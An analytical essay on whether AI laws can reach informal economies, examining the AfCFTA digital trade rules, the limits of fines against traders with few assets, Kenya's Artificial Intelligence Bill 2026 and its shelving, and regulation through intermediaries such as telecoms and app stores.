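# Can AI regulation reach economies dominated by informal activity?

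## What informality is, and what AI law assumes about the people it binds

The informal economy is work and trade outside business registration, tax, labour law and social security. It includes street vendors, home workshops, smallholders, motorcycle-taxi riders and cashiers whom registered supermarkets pay off the books. More than half of the world's workers earn their living this way.

AI laws and bills mostly address companies. They typically place duties on the *provider*, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it in their own activity. The duties are heavier for *high-risk* systems, those used in fields such as health, lending or hiring. Drafters tend to have in mind a firm with a name, an address, a payroll and a bank account. Countries with large informal economies are now writing such rules. Kenyan lawmakers, for example, have drafted an AI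 bill. How far these rules can reach is an open question.

How easily regulators can enforce an AI rule in an informal economy depends largely on whom the rule has to reach. They can easily find a bank that uses AI to decide on a street vendor's loan. They would have more trouble finding the vendor, and even more finding a fraudster who clones the vendor's voice.

### Informal businesses and informal jobs

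Informality can describe a business or a job. An *informal enterprise* is a business that has not registered with the authorities as the law requires. *Informal employment* is work without legal or social protection, in law or in practice, whoever the employer is.

The official definitions of informality come from the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which meets under the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, and last revised them in 2023. As summarized by WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for poor workers in the informal economy, a business in the informal sector is typically not part of government, does not appear in a national register, has no legal existence separate from its owner, and keeps no complete set of accounts for tax. The lack of a separate legal existence makes a difference when a regulator wants to fine such a business, because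 the business and the household share the same money.

Informal jobs also exist in formal businesses, though WIEGO says people commonly believe otherwise. Registered companies employ people informally when they do not provide the contract, sick pay or social insurance required by law. Domestic workers whom labour law does not cover are also in informal employment. Since 2018, statisticians have also had a "dependent contractor" category for people who work for profit but do not control how the work is organised or have their own access to the market. It includes home-based workers who produce to an intermediary's specification and people who get their tasks through a digital platform.

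Economists sort non-compliance by two margins: the *extensive margin* is whether a business registers at all, and the *intensive margin* is whether a registered business hides workers or sales. In *Informality*, a review of the economic research, Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025) define the intensive margin by workers without a contract. They add that many registered firms also underreport their revenue, so firms' compliance is rarely all or nothing. An unregistered phone-repair stall that answers customers with a chatbot is beyond an AI regulator's reach on the extensive margin. A registered lender that declares one scoring model and runs another is a problem on the intensive margin, but the inspector at least knows where to find it. Economists have three rival explanations of why businesses stay unregistered, and under each of them an AI regulator has the same immediate difficulty finding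 those businesses.

### How many people, and how much output

The ILO expects more than 2.1 billion people, or 57.7 per cent of the world's workers, to be in informal employment in 2026, according to Manila Bulletin's *Historically low jobless rates fail to lift millions from working poverty* (2026). The share was 57.9 per cent in 2025, according to UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*, and has barely changed since 2015. In sub-Saharan Africa it is nearly nine in ten. In 2024, 91.4 per cent of working women there were in informal employment, compared with 86.0 per cent of working men, according to UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment*.

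Informality rates vary enormously between countries. In the table, the rates by income group come from Macao News' *Global employment outlook marred by stalled progress and looming risks*, and the regional rates come from Lennon's UN News article, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*. Both draw on the ILO's January 2026 report.

| Group of countries | Informal share of employment |
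|---|---|
| Low-income | 90.2% |
| Lower-middle-income | 83.4% |
| Upper-middle-income | 53% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | nearly 90% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 51.1% |
| Central and Western Asia | 31.5% |
| Eastern Europe | 13.8% |
| Northern, Southern and Western Europe | 3.6% |

Lennon places the 2.1 billion in the "informal sector", which is the confusion WIEGO warns about. The figure counts informal jobs, including those inside registered companies, so it doesn't show how many businesses are unregistered. The notes to Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) add further cautions. National surveys differ in design, so comparisons between countries are rough. The series counts growing food for one's own household as employment, so it includes farmers who sell nothing and whom an AI regulator has no reason to deal with. Informality is a property of the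 job, so a teacher with a contract who sells clothes at weekends has one formal job and one informal one. The series also leaves out illegal activity, so it doesn't count a person who lives by phone fraud as an informal worker.

The informal sector's share of employment also differs from its share of output, and writers often confuse the two. Ulyssea and colleagues put the sector at 30 to 70 per cent of GDP and 20 to 80 per cent of the labour force in most low- and middle-income countries. For sub-Saharan Africa, Afronomicslaw's *The Informal Economy and African-Language AI in the AfCFTA Digital Trade Regime* (2026), an essay on a blog about international economic law, gives about 89 per cent of employment between 2000 and 2016 and an estimated 40 per cent of GDP. The same essay opens by calling the informal sector "90 percent of Africa's economic engine", which is roughly true of employment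 but wrong for output.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that the formal tenth of the workforce produces 60 per cent of output, or about twelve times as much per worker as the informal majority. That exaggerates the gap, since people with informal jobs in registered companies add to formal output, but formal workers almost certainly produce more. Kenya's small businesses show a similar pattern. As of 2016, the country had 7.4 million micro, small and medium enterprises, which engaged over 90 per cent of the active labour force and produced about a third of GDP (Mehmood 2024). Some of those businesses are registered, so these figures don't measure informality.

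A rule that binds only registered companies may cover most of a country's output, and probably most of its large AI systems, while leaving out most of the country's workers. Because informal businesses produce little per worker, the state also has little to collect when it fines one.

### Registration, licensing and the employer

Regulation through firms relies on three things, one of which is registration. A register links a trading name to a person and a place, so an authority knows where to send a questionnaire, an inspector or a summons. If a business is not registered, officials have to find it before they can question it.

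Under licensing, a business must show the state what it intends to do before it starts, and the state can withdraw permission later. This works only if somebody notices who is operating without a licence, which is feasible for a hospital's diagnostic system or a bank's lending model. An unregistered market trader may stand in public view all day, but an inspector who walks past the stall won't see the chatbot running on the trader's phone.

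Employer liability shifts supervision from the state to firms. Courts in most legal systems hold a company liable for harm its employees cause in the course of their work. The company therefore has a financial reason to stop a clerk from misusing customers' data, and the state doesn't have to catch the clerk itself. People who work alone for themselves have no employer, and an unpaid relative who helps at a stall has none with enough money to be worth suing. When the worker is undeclared or a dependent contractor, the victim may first have to prove that an employment relationship existed.

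So the state needs a known addressee, conduct that outsiders can see, and a penalty it can collect. A registered bank that deploys a credit model usually meets all three conditions, while the trader with the chatbot may meet none.

### A trade agreement that leaves out the unregistered

The assumption appears, for example, in the digital trade rules of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA). In the preamble of the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade*, which dates from February 2024, the member states declare themselves determined to ensure "the inclusion of all peoples and businesses". The annexes, which date from a year later and are compiled in AfCFTA (2025), include one on rules of origin, which determine who counts as African for trade preferences. That annex defines an "enterprise" as "any juridical person duly constituted, registered, or otherwise incorporated"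 under a member's laws. A juridical person is an entity with its own legal existence, such as a company.

To count as an *African-owned* enterprise, the entity must also have African owners who control it and hold more than half of its equity, and it must maintain "substantial business operations" in a member state. Suppose a woman buys cloth in Lomé and sells it in Accra through a messaging app. She is the sole owner and runs the business herself, but she has never incorporated, so her business never reaches the ownership test.

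The Afronomicslaw essay criticizes this definition and proposes that states accept a record of transactions, activity on a platform or sustained use of mobile money (payment accounts held on a phone) in place of registration. Its claim that the protocol "excludes" the informal sector is too strong. Under the annex, African content also qualifies for preferences when "persons of State Parties" trade it, and under the protocol such a person can be an individual who does business in another member state. But that individual must also maintain substantial business operations, and it is far from obvious what this could mean for someone with two bags of cloth. The essay's more careful claim, that informal traders have no clear route in, is easier to defend.

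The definition governs benefits, but the texts are looser about duties. The protocol obliges member states to make "enterprises" publish their policies on personal data, yet does not define the word. The annex on online safety requires enterprises that are registered "or operating" in the country to publish their policies. Read literally, "or operating" could cover the cloth seller, who would then have to publish a written policy on online safety. The drafters must choose between a narrow definition that keeps informal traders from the benefits and a wide one that subjects them to paperwork requirements no authority is likely to enforce.

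### When a fine deters

Suppose that a rule does cover the informal trader. Whether the trader obeys depends partly on what happens to those who do not. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), treated the decision to break a rule as a comparison between the gain and the expected punishment. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, took up a complication in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986): some people cannot pay. A person is *judgment-proof* who has too few assets to pay the penalty that the law sets. Put together, the two ideas give a simple condition. A person complies if

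p × min(F, W) ≥ c

Here p is the chance of being sanctioned, F is the fine, W is what the state can collect from the person, min(F, W) is the smaller of F and W, and c is the cost of complying.

To illustrate the cap with invented numbers, suppose a trader has a 1 per cent chance of being fined 5,000,000 shillings, has 40,000 shillings the state could collect, and would pay 10,000 shillings to comply. Because the state can take only 40,000 shillings, the expected loss is 400 shillings, a twenty-fifth of the cost of complying, and a trader who does the sum will ignore the rule. A legislator could still reasonably think the fine severe enough, because a trader able to pay it in full would face an expected loss of 50,000 shillings, five times the cost of complying.

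Raising the fine does nothing here, because any fine above 40,000 shillings has the same effect as a fine of 40,000. A poor state therefore cannot use the cheapest tool that Becker's reasoning offers, which is to make up for a shortage of inspectors with heavier fines. To make compliance worthwhile, the government would have to raise the chance of a sanction from 1 per cent to 25, or cut the cost of compliance to 400 shillings. No amount of inspection is enough for a trader with less than 10,000 shillings to lose, since even certain punishment costs less than complying. A registered company with 5,000,000 shillings in the bank, facing the same rule and the same few inspectors, has an expected loss of 50,000 and complies.

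The same arithmetic applies to the decision to register. Registration puts a trader on the inspectors' list and so raises p. If p rose from 1 to 10 per cent, the expected loss would rise from 400 to 4,000 shillings. That is still too little to make the trader follow the AI rule, but the extra 3,600 shillings is a reason not to register.

Prison terms escape the cap, because a person with no savings still has liberty to lose. If J is the sum that someone would give to avoid the prison term, the left-hand side becomes p × (min(F, W) + J). With the invented numbers, J has to reach 960,000 shillings before the trader complies, and many people would dread prison that much. The threat still shrinks with p, however, and while a fine only transfers money, as Becker pointed out, a prison term uses up the prisoner's time and the state's budget. Prison is also out of proportion to most breaches of an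 AI law, and few legislatures would want to jail a hairdresser over a missing risk assessment. Losing an account that a trader's business depends on can escape the cap as well, since nobody has to collect anything.

The condition is a crude model of how people behave. Some obey rules because they think the rules are fair or because their neighbours obey them, and many break rules they have never heard of. The condition is more reliable for identifying where fines are useless than for predicting who will comply.

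### Who is using the AI, and on whom

Three situations tend to get mixed up in discussions of AI and the informal economy, and they need different rules.

AI is easiest to regulate when a formal company uses it on informal people. The standard case is credit scoring, where a lender uses phone or payment records to estimate whether a street vendor will repay. The lender is registered, often needs a licence, and has money that a court can reach. The vendor's status does not affect the lender's duties, provided that the law gives rights to persons and not only to registered businesses. The African protocol is well drafted on this point. Its members must protect the personal data of "natural persons engaged in digital trade" and help them bring complaints across borders, and no one has to show a business certificate first. Many informal workers are already in such companies' records. According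 to the UN Statistics Division, 79 per cent of the world's adults had an account with a bank, a mobile-money service or a similar institution in 2025. The problems that can arise here are on the intensive margin, such as a lender concealing how it scores people or a vendor never learning that a model turned her down.

Informal businesses also use AI themselves for ordinary purposes. The ILO has run a pilot centred on Kenya with SABY, a business adviser that entrepreneurs consult through WhatsApp. It builds on Start and Improve Your Business, an ILO training course that, as Mehmood notes, has reached over 15 million people worldwide. According to Tsipursky's *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (2026), 838 entrepreneurs had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with SABY by July 2026, about 76 each, on matters such as stock records, staffing and growth. These counts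 are evidence of use, but it is unknown whether anyone's profits rose or how many users run unregistered businesses. Other reports of small businesses taking up AI have the same gaps, including the account in Capital FM's *From Crop Disease to Customer Data* (2026) of a Nairobi barbershop that learned from an AI tool that it had about 180 loyal customers a month.

In this kind of use, the owner is the person most likely to suffer from a mistake. Tsipursky notes that a trader who buys stock with borrowed money bears the whole cost of a bad demand forecast, and describes a hypothetical Nairobi tailor whose AI assistant saves half an hour on each batch of orders until one error in the quantity of fabric cancels most of the savings. Such a trader or tailor is legally a deployer. Requiring these owners to write risk assessments and keep logs would mainly protect the owners themselves, and the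 deterrence condition suggests they would not comply. Duties to test the tool, state its limits and correct its errors are better placed on the provider, which in SABY's case is a UN agency with a known address. Customers also have something at stake, because a list of 180 regulars is personal data.

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to harm others, for example through fraud, impersonation or fake sexual images. The people who do it may have no connection with the informal economy. A fraudster may be a student, a salaried clerk or a gang member, and a market trader is no more suspect than anyone else. People who misuse AI do not appear on any register as users of AI, and no licensing scheme would bring them in.

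Criminal law binds people whether or not they register. A law against fraud applies to everyone within its territory, and a prosecutor need only prove the deception. The victim of a cloned-voice scam is therefore in a different position from a customer of an unlicensed chatbot, because the offender already has a legal duty and the difficulty is finding and punishing them. Fines deter poorly here too. In the deterrence condition, c becomes the takings that the offender gives up by obeying the law. In a hypothetical scam that brings in 200,000 shillings, an offender who has spent the money and has only 40,000 that the state can seize still gains even if fined every time. Prison is the remaining option, but it deters little when the police seldom identify anyone.

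States can also place duties on the companies whose services the offender uses. The AfCFTA's annex on online safety includes computer-generated images in its definition of child sexual abuse material, and it obliges member states to require digital platforms to counter the spread of such material. A regulator oversees the platform, while the offender is subject to the criminal courts whether registered or not.

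## Should countries pass general AI laws now?

A general AI law sets duties for AI across the whole economy, whereas a sectoral rule covers a single field such as lending or medicine. Kenya has a draft general law, the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, which the nominated senator Karen Nyamu published in February. Supporters want a regulator and a list of offences in place while AI is still spreading. Sceptics think a state that cannot enforce its existing digital laws gains little from another one. Press accounts have misreported some of the bill's contents, so this section describes the text before the arguments.

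### What Kenya's bill contains

The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) gives senators a summary of the bill's provisions, and Oraro & Company Advocates' *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* reproduces the clauses with the firm's comments.

The bill would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The President would appoint the Commissioner, with Parliament's approval, from three candidates ranked by the Public Service Commission. The office could enter premises on reasonable notice, inspect AI systems and records, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose administrative fines. It would also investigate complaints and supervise trials of new systems.

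The Commissioner would sort AI systems into four classes. Systems of unacceptable risk, which pose "severe threats", would be illegal except where regulations allow them. High-risk systems are those in "critical sectors", including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. The other two classes are limited risk and minimal risk. The bill gives little more detail than this. The minister for information and communication would set the detailed criteria later, in regulations, so a business reading the bill today often cannot tell which class its system belongs to.

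Providers and deployers of a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before putting it into use, and act to reduce the risks. They would also have to make its decisions explainable and keep records of its inputs, training data, outputs and performance for at least five years. Providers and deployers of any AI system, whatever its level of risk, would have to tell the people it affects what it is for, what its limits are, how much of the decision it makes and what they have done about bias. If the system is likely to affect employment, they would also have to assess how many jobs it might displace and arrange measures such as retraining.

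The Commissioner would keep a public register of high-risk systems. For these systems, the bill requires an impact assessment before deployment and an annual compliance report, which only the provider has to send. It does not require registration or annual impact assessments, although HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) lists both as mandatory. The Commissioner would have to fill the register from the compliance reports, inspections and whatever companies hand over on request.

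Many breaches are crimes. Anyone who deploys a banned system, deploys a high-risk one without a risk assessment, or skips a workforce assessment faces a fine of up to 5 million shillings, up to two years in prison, or both. The same penalty applies to anyone who makes or spreads AI-generated content that uses a person's image, voice or likeness without explicit consent, if the content causes or is likely to cause harm, misinformation, defamation or a breach of privacy. Anyone who fails to make the required disclosures or obstructs the office faces a fine of up to 1 million shillings, up to six months in prison, or both. When a company commits an offence, any director or officer who knew of it and did not exercise due diligence is also guilty.

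Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, also mentions fines set as a percentage of turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither appears in the digest or the clauses. A fine that rises with turnover would burden a large bank. The flat maximum in the bill is a trivial sum for such a bank but more than most market traders will ever own.

The draft also contains errors. The penalty clause refers to offences "under section 34", but clause 34 concerns public bodies and the offences are in clause 35. A committee could correct this quickly, but if it remains, defence lawyers could use it to contest charges.

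### A trader who sells on account

Suppose a trader named Achieng sells flour and cooking oil from an unregistered stall in Nairobi. Her regular customers buy on credit and pay at the end of the month. An app on her phone uses her sales notes and mobile-money messages to rate each customer as a good or bad risk, and she mostly follows its ratings.

Achieng is a deployer under Kenya's bill, which defines the term as any "natural or legal person" who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional capacity. The definition has no size threshold and covers unregistered businesses, so on paper the bill binds Achieng just as it binds a bank. Kenya's drafters have thus avoided the flaw in the African trade annex, which defines an enterprise by registration.

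Her app may or may not be high-risk, depending on regulations that nobody has written. In a June alert, Oraro & Company Advocates' *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the firm warned that classifying by sector could put a small business that uses AI for bookkeeping in the same class as a bank that uses it to decide on loans. Achieng's case is harder to wave away than bookkeeping, because her app helps decide who eats on credit until payday. If the minister puts it in the high-risk class, her position is roughly this:

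| Duty | What it asks of a stallholder | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers what the app is for, its limits, and how far it decides | A conversation across the counter | 1 million shillings, six months |
| Tell customers what she has done about bias | Knowledge that only the app's maker has | 1 million shillings, six months |
| Assess the risks before using it | A written assessment, and someone trained to make one | 5 million shillings, two years |
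| Keep five years of inputs, training data, outputs and performance figures | Files that she has never seen | No specific offence; perhaps an administrative fine |
| Let a qualified person overrule the app | She overrules it when she likes; regulations would settle whether she is "qualified" | No specific offence |
| Assess the effect on jobs | Applies only if the app is likely to affect a job, such as that of a cousin she pays to keep the debt book | 5 million shillings, two years |

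She can carry out the duties that only involve talking. The written duties require staff, and the one about training data requires an app maker who has the data and will share it. Many makers could not share it. According to Ngugi, Kenya's AI sector consists largely of start-ups that adapt open-source tools for local use. Such a start-up counts as the provider, although another company may have trained the model on data that the start-up never saw.

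Another clause is meant to protect Achieng's customers, but its wording is flawed. When an automated decision significantly affects someone, the "user" must offer human review and a chance to contest it. The bill defines a user as anyone who interacts with an AI system or is affected by one. Read literally, this makes a customer whom Achieng refuses responsible for providing his own review. The drafters presumably meant the deployer.

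It is hard to name an authority that would know of Achieng. The Commissioner's register would list systems, so it might include the app but would not include her. She is not in the company registry either. The county government may know of her stall if it collects a fee for the pitch, but the bill gives counties seats on an advisory committee and a part in public education, with no clear role in inspection. The Commissioner may delegate powers to a regulator established by an Act of Parliament, which describes the Communications Authority better than a market office. "Authorized officers" may also act for the Commissioner, and that term might include county staff if read generously.

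Even her address is uncertain. *The Senate Bills Tracker* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026) lists a bill on street naming and property addressing, published in August 2024, which senators debated in August 2026 but had not yet voted on. The app's maker and her mobile-money company do have her phone number. The Commissioner would most likely hear of her through a complaint from a customer she had turned down. If that ever happened, most of a 5-million-shilling fine would be wasted on her, for the reasons given under the deterrence condition.

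### The case for legislating now

Supporters of a general law can reply that Achieng is the wrong test, because most of the serious harm comes from elsewhere and some of it has already arrived. iAfrica, a news site, reports concern in Kenya about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) ahead of future elections. It also reports that on 6 February the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition, in which the petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. Nyamu published her bill thirteen days later. Her aim, according to Nyarangi (2026) in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*, is to fill gaps in existing statutes, including the Data Protection Act.

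The companies that use AI on the largest number of people are also formal, and their decisions affect informal workers as much as anyone else. In *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, Monyango argues that because AI has growing influence over hiring, lending and insurance, institutions rather than algorithms must answer for the outcomes. A law could hold these institutions accountable even if it never reached informal businesses such as market stalls.

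Some lawyers who advise companies that regulators could easily find want general AI laws now. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, questioned 27 Nigerian lawyers in 2024 and then held a focus group with seven more from finance, insurance and other corporate work. One participant from a financial technology company admitted that it depended heavily on AI but had no formal policy on it. Another worked for a multinational that had adopted its parent's global policy without adapting it to Nigeria. A third said the lack of regulation "puts us at risk".

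The lawyers are a small, self-selected sample. The 27 respondents volunteered from a WhatsApp group of about 400 and answered an online form, and lawyers may be inclined to think that a problem needs a law. Respondents complained of weak enforcement and of regulators who did not understand the technology, and several thought imported frameworks unsuited to Nigeria. They still asked for enforceable law, treating weak institutions as a reason to design the law well rather than to go without one.

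The bill's offence on synthetic media, like criminal law generally, would also bind people who aren't on any register. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because Kenya already has a Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act. Still, a victim would benefit from an offence that covers fake images directly, rather than having to rely on a law written for something else. The wording needs work, since Oraro & Company Advocates point out that it has no clear defence for a small business that used an image tool honestly and took reasonable care. The firm calls the bill's punishments "reasonable and proportionate" in its commentary on the clauses but worries about disproportionate penalties in its June alert, which suggests that the bill looks harsher when a reader has small businesses in mind.

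The last argument for passing a law now is that officials learn to question a credit model by handling complaints and demanding documents from lenders, and they need legal power to demand those documents. A state that waits until it has experts gives nobody a reason to become one. Nyamu's bill allows for some of this learning through supervised trials, power to delegate to existing regulators, and a ministerial review of the Act every three years.

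*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect support. It examines rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas surveyed, such as risk assessment and serious incident reporting, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. Four in five of the institutions involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

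A legislator could read those figures as proof that soft law leaves officials as observers, while a sceptic of general AI laws could read them as proof that existing regulators already do most of the work under their current mandates. The survey covers one point in time and doesn't show which approach protects people better. Schwab and colleagues single out Kenya and Nigeria for drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in their sample. As of August 2026, Nigeria was still drafting its proposals, which are part of a digital economy bill.

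### The case for waiting, or for a smaller law

Two technology law scholars, Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, make the sceptical argument in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). They agree that Africa needs AI legislation but worry that a new AI act would go unenforced, as earlier digital laws have. Many African countries have passed data protection acts but never set up the oversight body, or set one up without the money to enforce the law.

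Yilma and Mutung'u also object to the European template. Kenya's and Ethiopia's AI bills both follow the European Union's AI Act in sorting systems by risk, just as the first African data protection and cybercrime laws drew on European texts. Yilma and Mutung'u think such laws assume mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. They suggest that this mismatch with local conditions is perhaps why data protection rules work badly. Their caution is justified, because an underfunded authority would also fail to enforce a law its own parliament had written from scratch.

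Even the EU has struggled to set up the enforcement that its own template requires. Only eight of its 27 member states had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline, although the EU has an AI Office of around 140 staff and has had data protection law in force since 2018 (Chowdhury and Das, 2026, *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*).

Oraro & Company Advocates also note the borrowing, but they think Kenya's drafters copied the EU's tiers without the parts that make them workable, namely clear criteria for each class and duties in proportion to the risk. They want the criteria in the act itself, lighter duties for small businesses that use off-the-shelf tools, and protection for those that make an honest effort to comply. These changes would bring the bill closer to the EU's law, whereas Yilma and Mutung'u's criticism calls for a different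 starting point, such as a study of how companies and public services already use AI in Kenya. Oraro's changes would be enough for Achieng, because a rule that scaled duties to size would leave her with only the conversation across the counter.

Chowdhury and Das, who both worked in Bangladesh's civil service, offer the sceptics' best-known type of evidence, which is that governments promise offices and then do not open them. Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy called for an AI Ethics Council, which still did not exist in April 2026. Ghana launched a strategy in October 2023 and its cabinet approved it in February 2026, but its Responsible AI Office did not exist in April 2026 either. Rwanda adopted its national AI policy in April 2023 and put the cost at US$76.5 million over five years. As of 2023 it had raised US$1.2 million, less than 2 per cent of that, and its Responsible AI Office had not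 opened by April 2026.

The Rwandan sum is weaker evidence than it seems, because it dates from the year of adoption, with four years of fundraising still to come. The closed office is stronger evidence, but, like the cases of Ghana and Indonesia, it concerns a policy, which does not oblige anyone to act. Kenya's bill would establish its office by statute and set deadlines, including seven days from notice of a vacancy for the Public Service Commission to invite applications for Commissioner. The idle data protection acts are a better comparison for the bill because they are also statutes, and they suggest that a statute does not guarantee an office.

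The bill's obvious gap is funding. The Commissioner would depend on whatever the National Assembly allocates, plus grants and gifts, and the digest gives no estimate of the cost. The office would also compete for money with Kenya's national AI strategy of March 2025, which needs at least 152 billion shillings by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*. If legislators have to choose between data centres and inspectors, they will probably fund the data centres.

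Chowdhury and Das argue that an unenforced law does harm because it gives citizens and investors false assurance. They offer no evidence that anyone has been misled, and part of their own argument counts against the claim. They write that the people most exposed to harmful AI, including informal workers and rural women, are the least likely to invoke the law's protections. Many of these people have probably never heard of the protections, so they cannot be reassured by them. A regulator that exists only on paper is more likely to mislead investors, donors and ministers into believing that the problem has been dealt with.

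A law that is rarely enforced still exposes street traders to the familiar problem of officials demanding bribes. If almost every trader with a phone is in breach, any official who stops at a stall has an excuse to ask for money. The bill's power to enter premises would make this easier, and a small trader would find it hard to show that the official was wrong.

Opponents have sometimes overstated the burden. Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, warns that rules designed for billion-dollar companies could catch a university student who uses AI to write code or launches a small digital project. A student who uses AI to write code for her own purposes falls outside the definition of a deployer. If she launches a project that contains an AI system, she becomes a provider, a category with no exemption for amateurs. Her duties would usually be modest, but a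 crop-advice chatbot would fall under agriculture, one of the listed critical sectors, and she could face all the high-risk duties.

Large companies have also called for patience. In October, the telecoms group Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans published a policy paper calling for AI rules that are built around Africa's own economic circumstances and introduced in stages (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation*). Vodacom has an interest in this approach, because a telecom operator would be among the first businesses that any AI regulator visited, and phasing would give it more time whether or not it helped small traders. That interest does not make the argument wrong, and Yilma and Mutung'u, who do not share it, also see a need for local design.

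### The committee's recommendation

Nyamu's bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026 and went to the Senate's committee on information, communication and technology, which had until 2 May to report. On 7 August, the Parliament of Kenya's tracker still listed no report and showed the bill at the second reading stage. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page from the independent tracker Mzalendo, recorded no vote as of 10 August.

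In October the committee opposed the bill. Ngugi reported that it found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector, and that it expected the combination of heavy fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties to drive local developers out of the market. By 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed, saying that legislation should wait for a national AI policy (Whitehead 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

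This is a recommendation, and the Senate will make the decision. Senators can reject bills at second reading, as they did on 4 August with another of Nyamu's bills, on mining. If they passed this one, it would still need the National Assembly's approval and the President's assent. At the start of December 2026, Kenya therefore had no AI act, and the only bill under consideration had little chance of becoming law.

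The reported reasons for the committee's decision concern start-ups. They don't mention the 18.1 million people who worked in Kenya's informal sector in 2025, by the official count that Oraro & Company Advocates cite, or whether the Commissioner could have found them. The decision is therefore weak support for Yilma and Mutung'u, who object to laws without enforcement, because a committee that worries about harsh penalties assumes that somebody will impose them.

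### Whether a law helps before the capacity exists

The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Chowdhury and Das write that developing countries should not simply wait, because biased credit decisions, sexual deepfakes and unlawful facial recognition are already doing harm. They list four things that should come before a general AI law: government databases that can exchange data, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before AI is deployed, and a focus on two or three sectors. A regulator with real authority normally needs a statute, so part of what they want before the law also requires legislation.

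Supporters and sceptics of the bill still disagree about whether a law helps to build capacity or has to wait for it. Supporters expect a statutory office to attract a budget, staff and complaints, and to become competent by handling those complaints. Sceptics expect the office to stay unstaffed and the government to cite it as evidence that it is acting on AI.

The idle data protection acts support the sceptics. Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia complicate both sides' arguments, particularly the Kenyan committee's. All three began with a policy or strategy, as the committee now recommends, but two and a half to six years later none had opened the office it promised. Writing a policy first is no more reliable a way to build a regulator than passing a law too early.

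A narrower act would avoid much of the dispute. Parliament could pass the synthetic media offence on its own, with a good-faith defence, since police and prosecutors would enforce it without a Commissioner. It could place the high-risk duties on lenders, hospitals and insurers that already answer to a regulator, and use the bill's delegation clause to let those regulators inspect them. It could require small deployers only to tell customers that a machine is involved. This would leave gaps, above all for AI companies that no existing regulator supervises, and it would disappoint anyone who wants a single authority. The state could also enforce it without finding Achieng. Inspectors are unlikely to come to her stall under either version, but the two would differ in how they treat the company that makes her app and the bank that decides on her loan.

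## Regulating the formal companies that informal users depend on

A law that doesn't regulate Achieng's stall still has to apply to somebody. One position is that the state should regulate only the companies she depends on. These companies, called *intermediaries*, are the telecom operators, payment services, app stores, online platforms and AI providers that informal users rely on.

The argument has four premises. Informal users need formal inputs to use AI: a phone line, an app, the model behind it and often a payment account. Few companies supply each input. Those companies can see what their customers do and can refuse to serve them. They also have assets and licences to lose, so fines work on them even though they would not work on a stallholder. If all this is right, a regulator needs to list only a few dozen companies rather than several million traders.

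The easiest premise to accept is that informal workers need formal inputs. They already use WhatsApp and mobile payments, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI is reshaping the future of informal work in the Global South* (2025). Achieng could buy her flour from another unregistered trader, but no one in the market can provide a phone network.

There are few networks, payment services and app stores, but many more app makers. A regulator that tried to bind every Kenyan start-up would soon have to track down small firms again. It could instead regulate apps through the app stores, which already have power over app makers. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, complained that dominant firms act as "de facto private regulators" and gave Apple's and Google's commission fees as an example. The complaint was about prices, but a state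 that regulated through app stores would rely on the same power.

### Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers

The theory behind this position comes from Reinier Kraakman, a law professor at Harvard. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit a wrong but could have prevented it. He uses the term *gatekeeper liability* for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent companies. A company that wants to sell shares using false accounts needs an accountant to approve those accounts, so the law can stop the fraud by making the accountant afraid to sign.

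Kraakman set four conditions, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes and applies to the internet. The misconduct must be serious, and no practicable penalty can deter it directly. The gatekeepers must lack sufficient reason of their own to stop it. They must be able to stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. Legal rules must be able to make them detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent customers.

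A fraudster with no savings fits the first condition well. A hairdresser who has skipped a risk assessment is just as hard to punish, but her breach isn't serious, so the theory doesn't justify requiring a phone company to police her.

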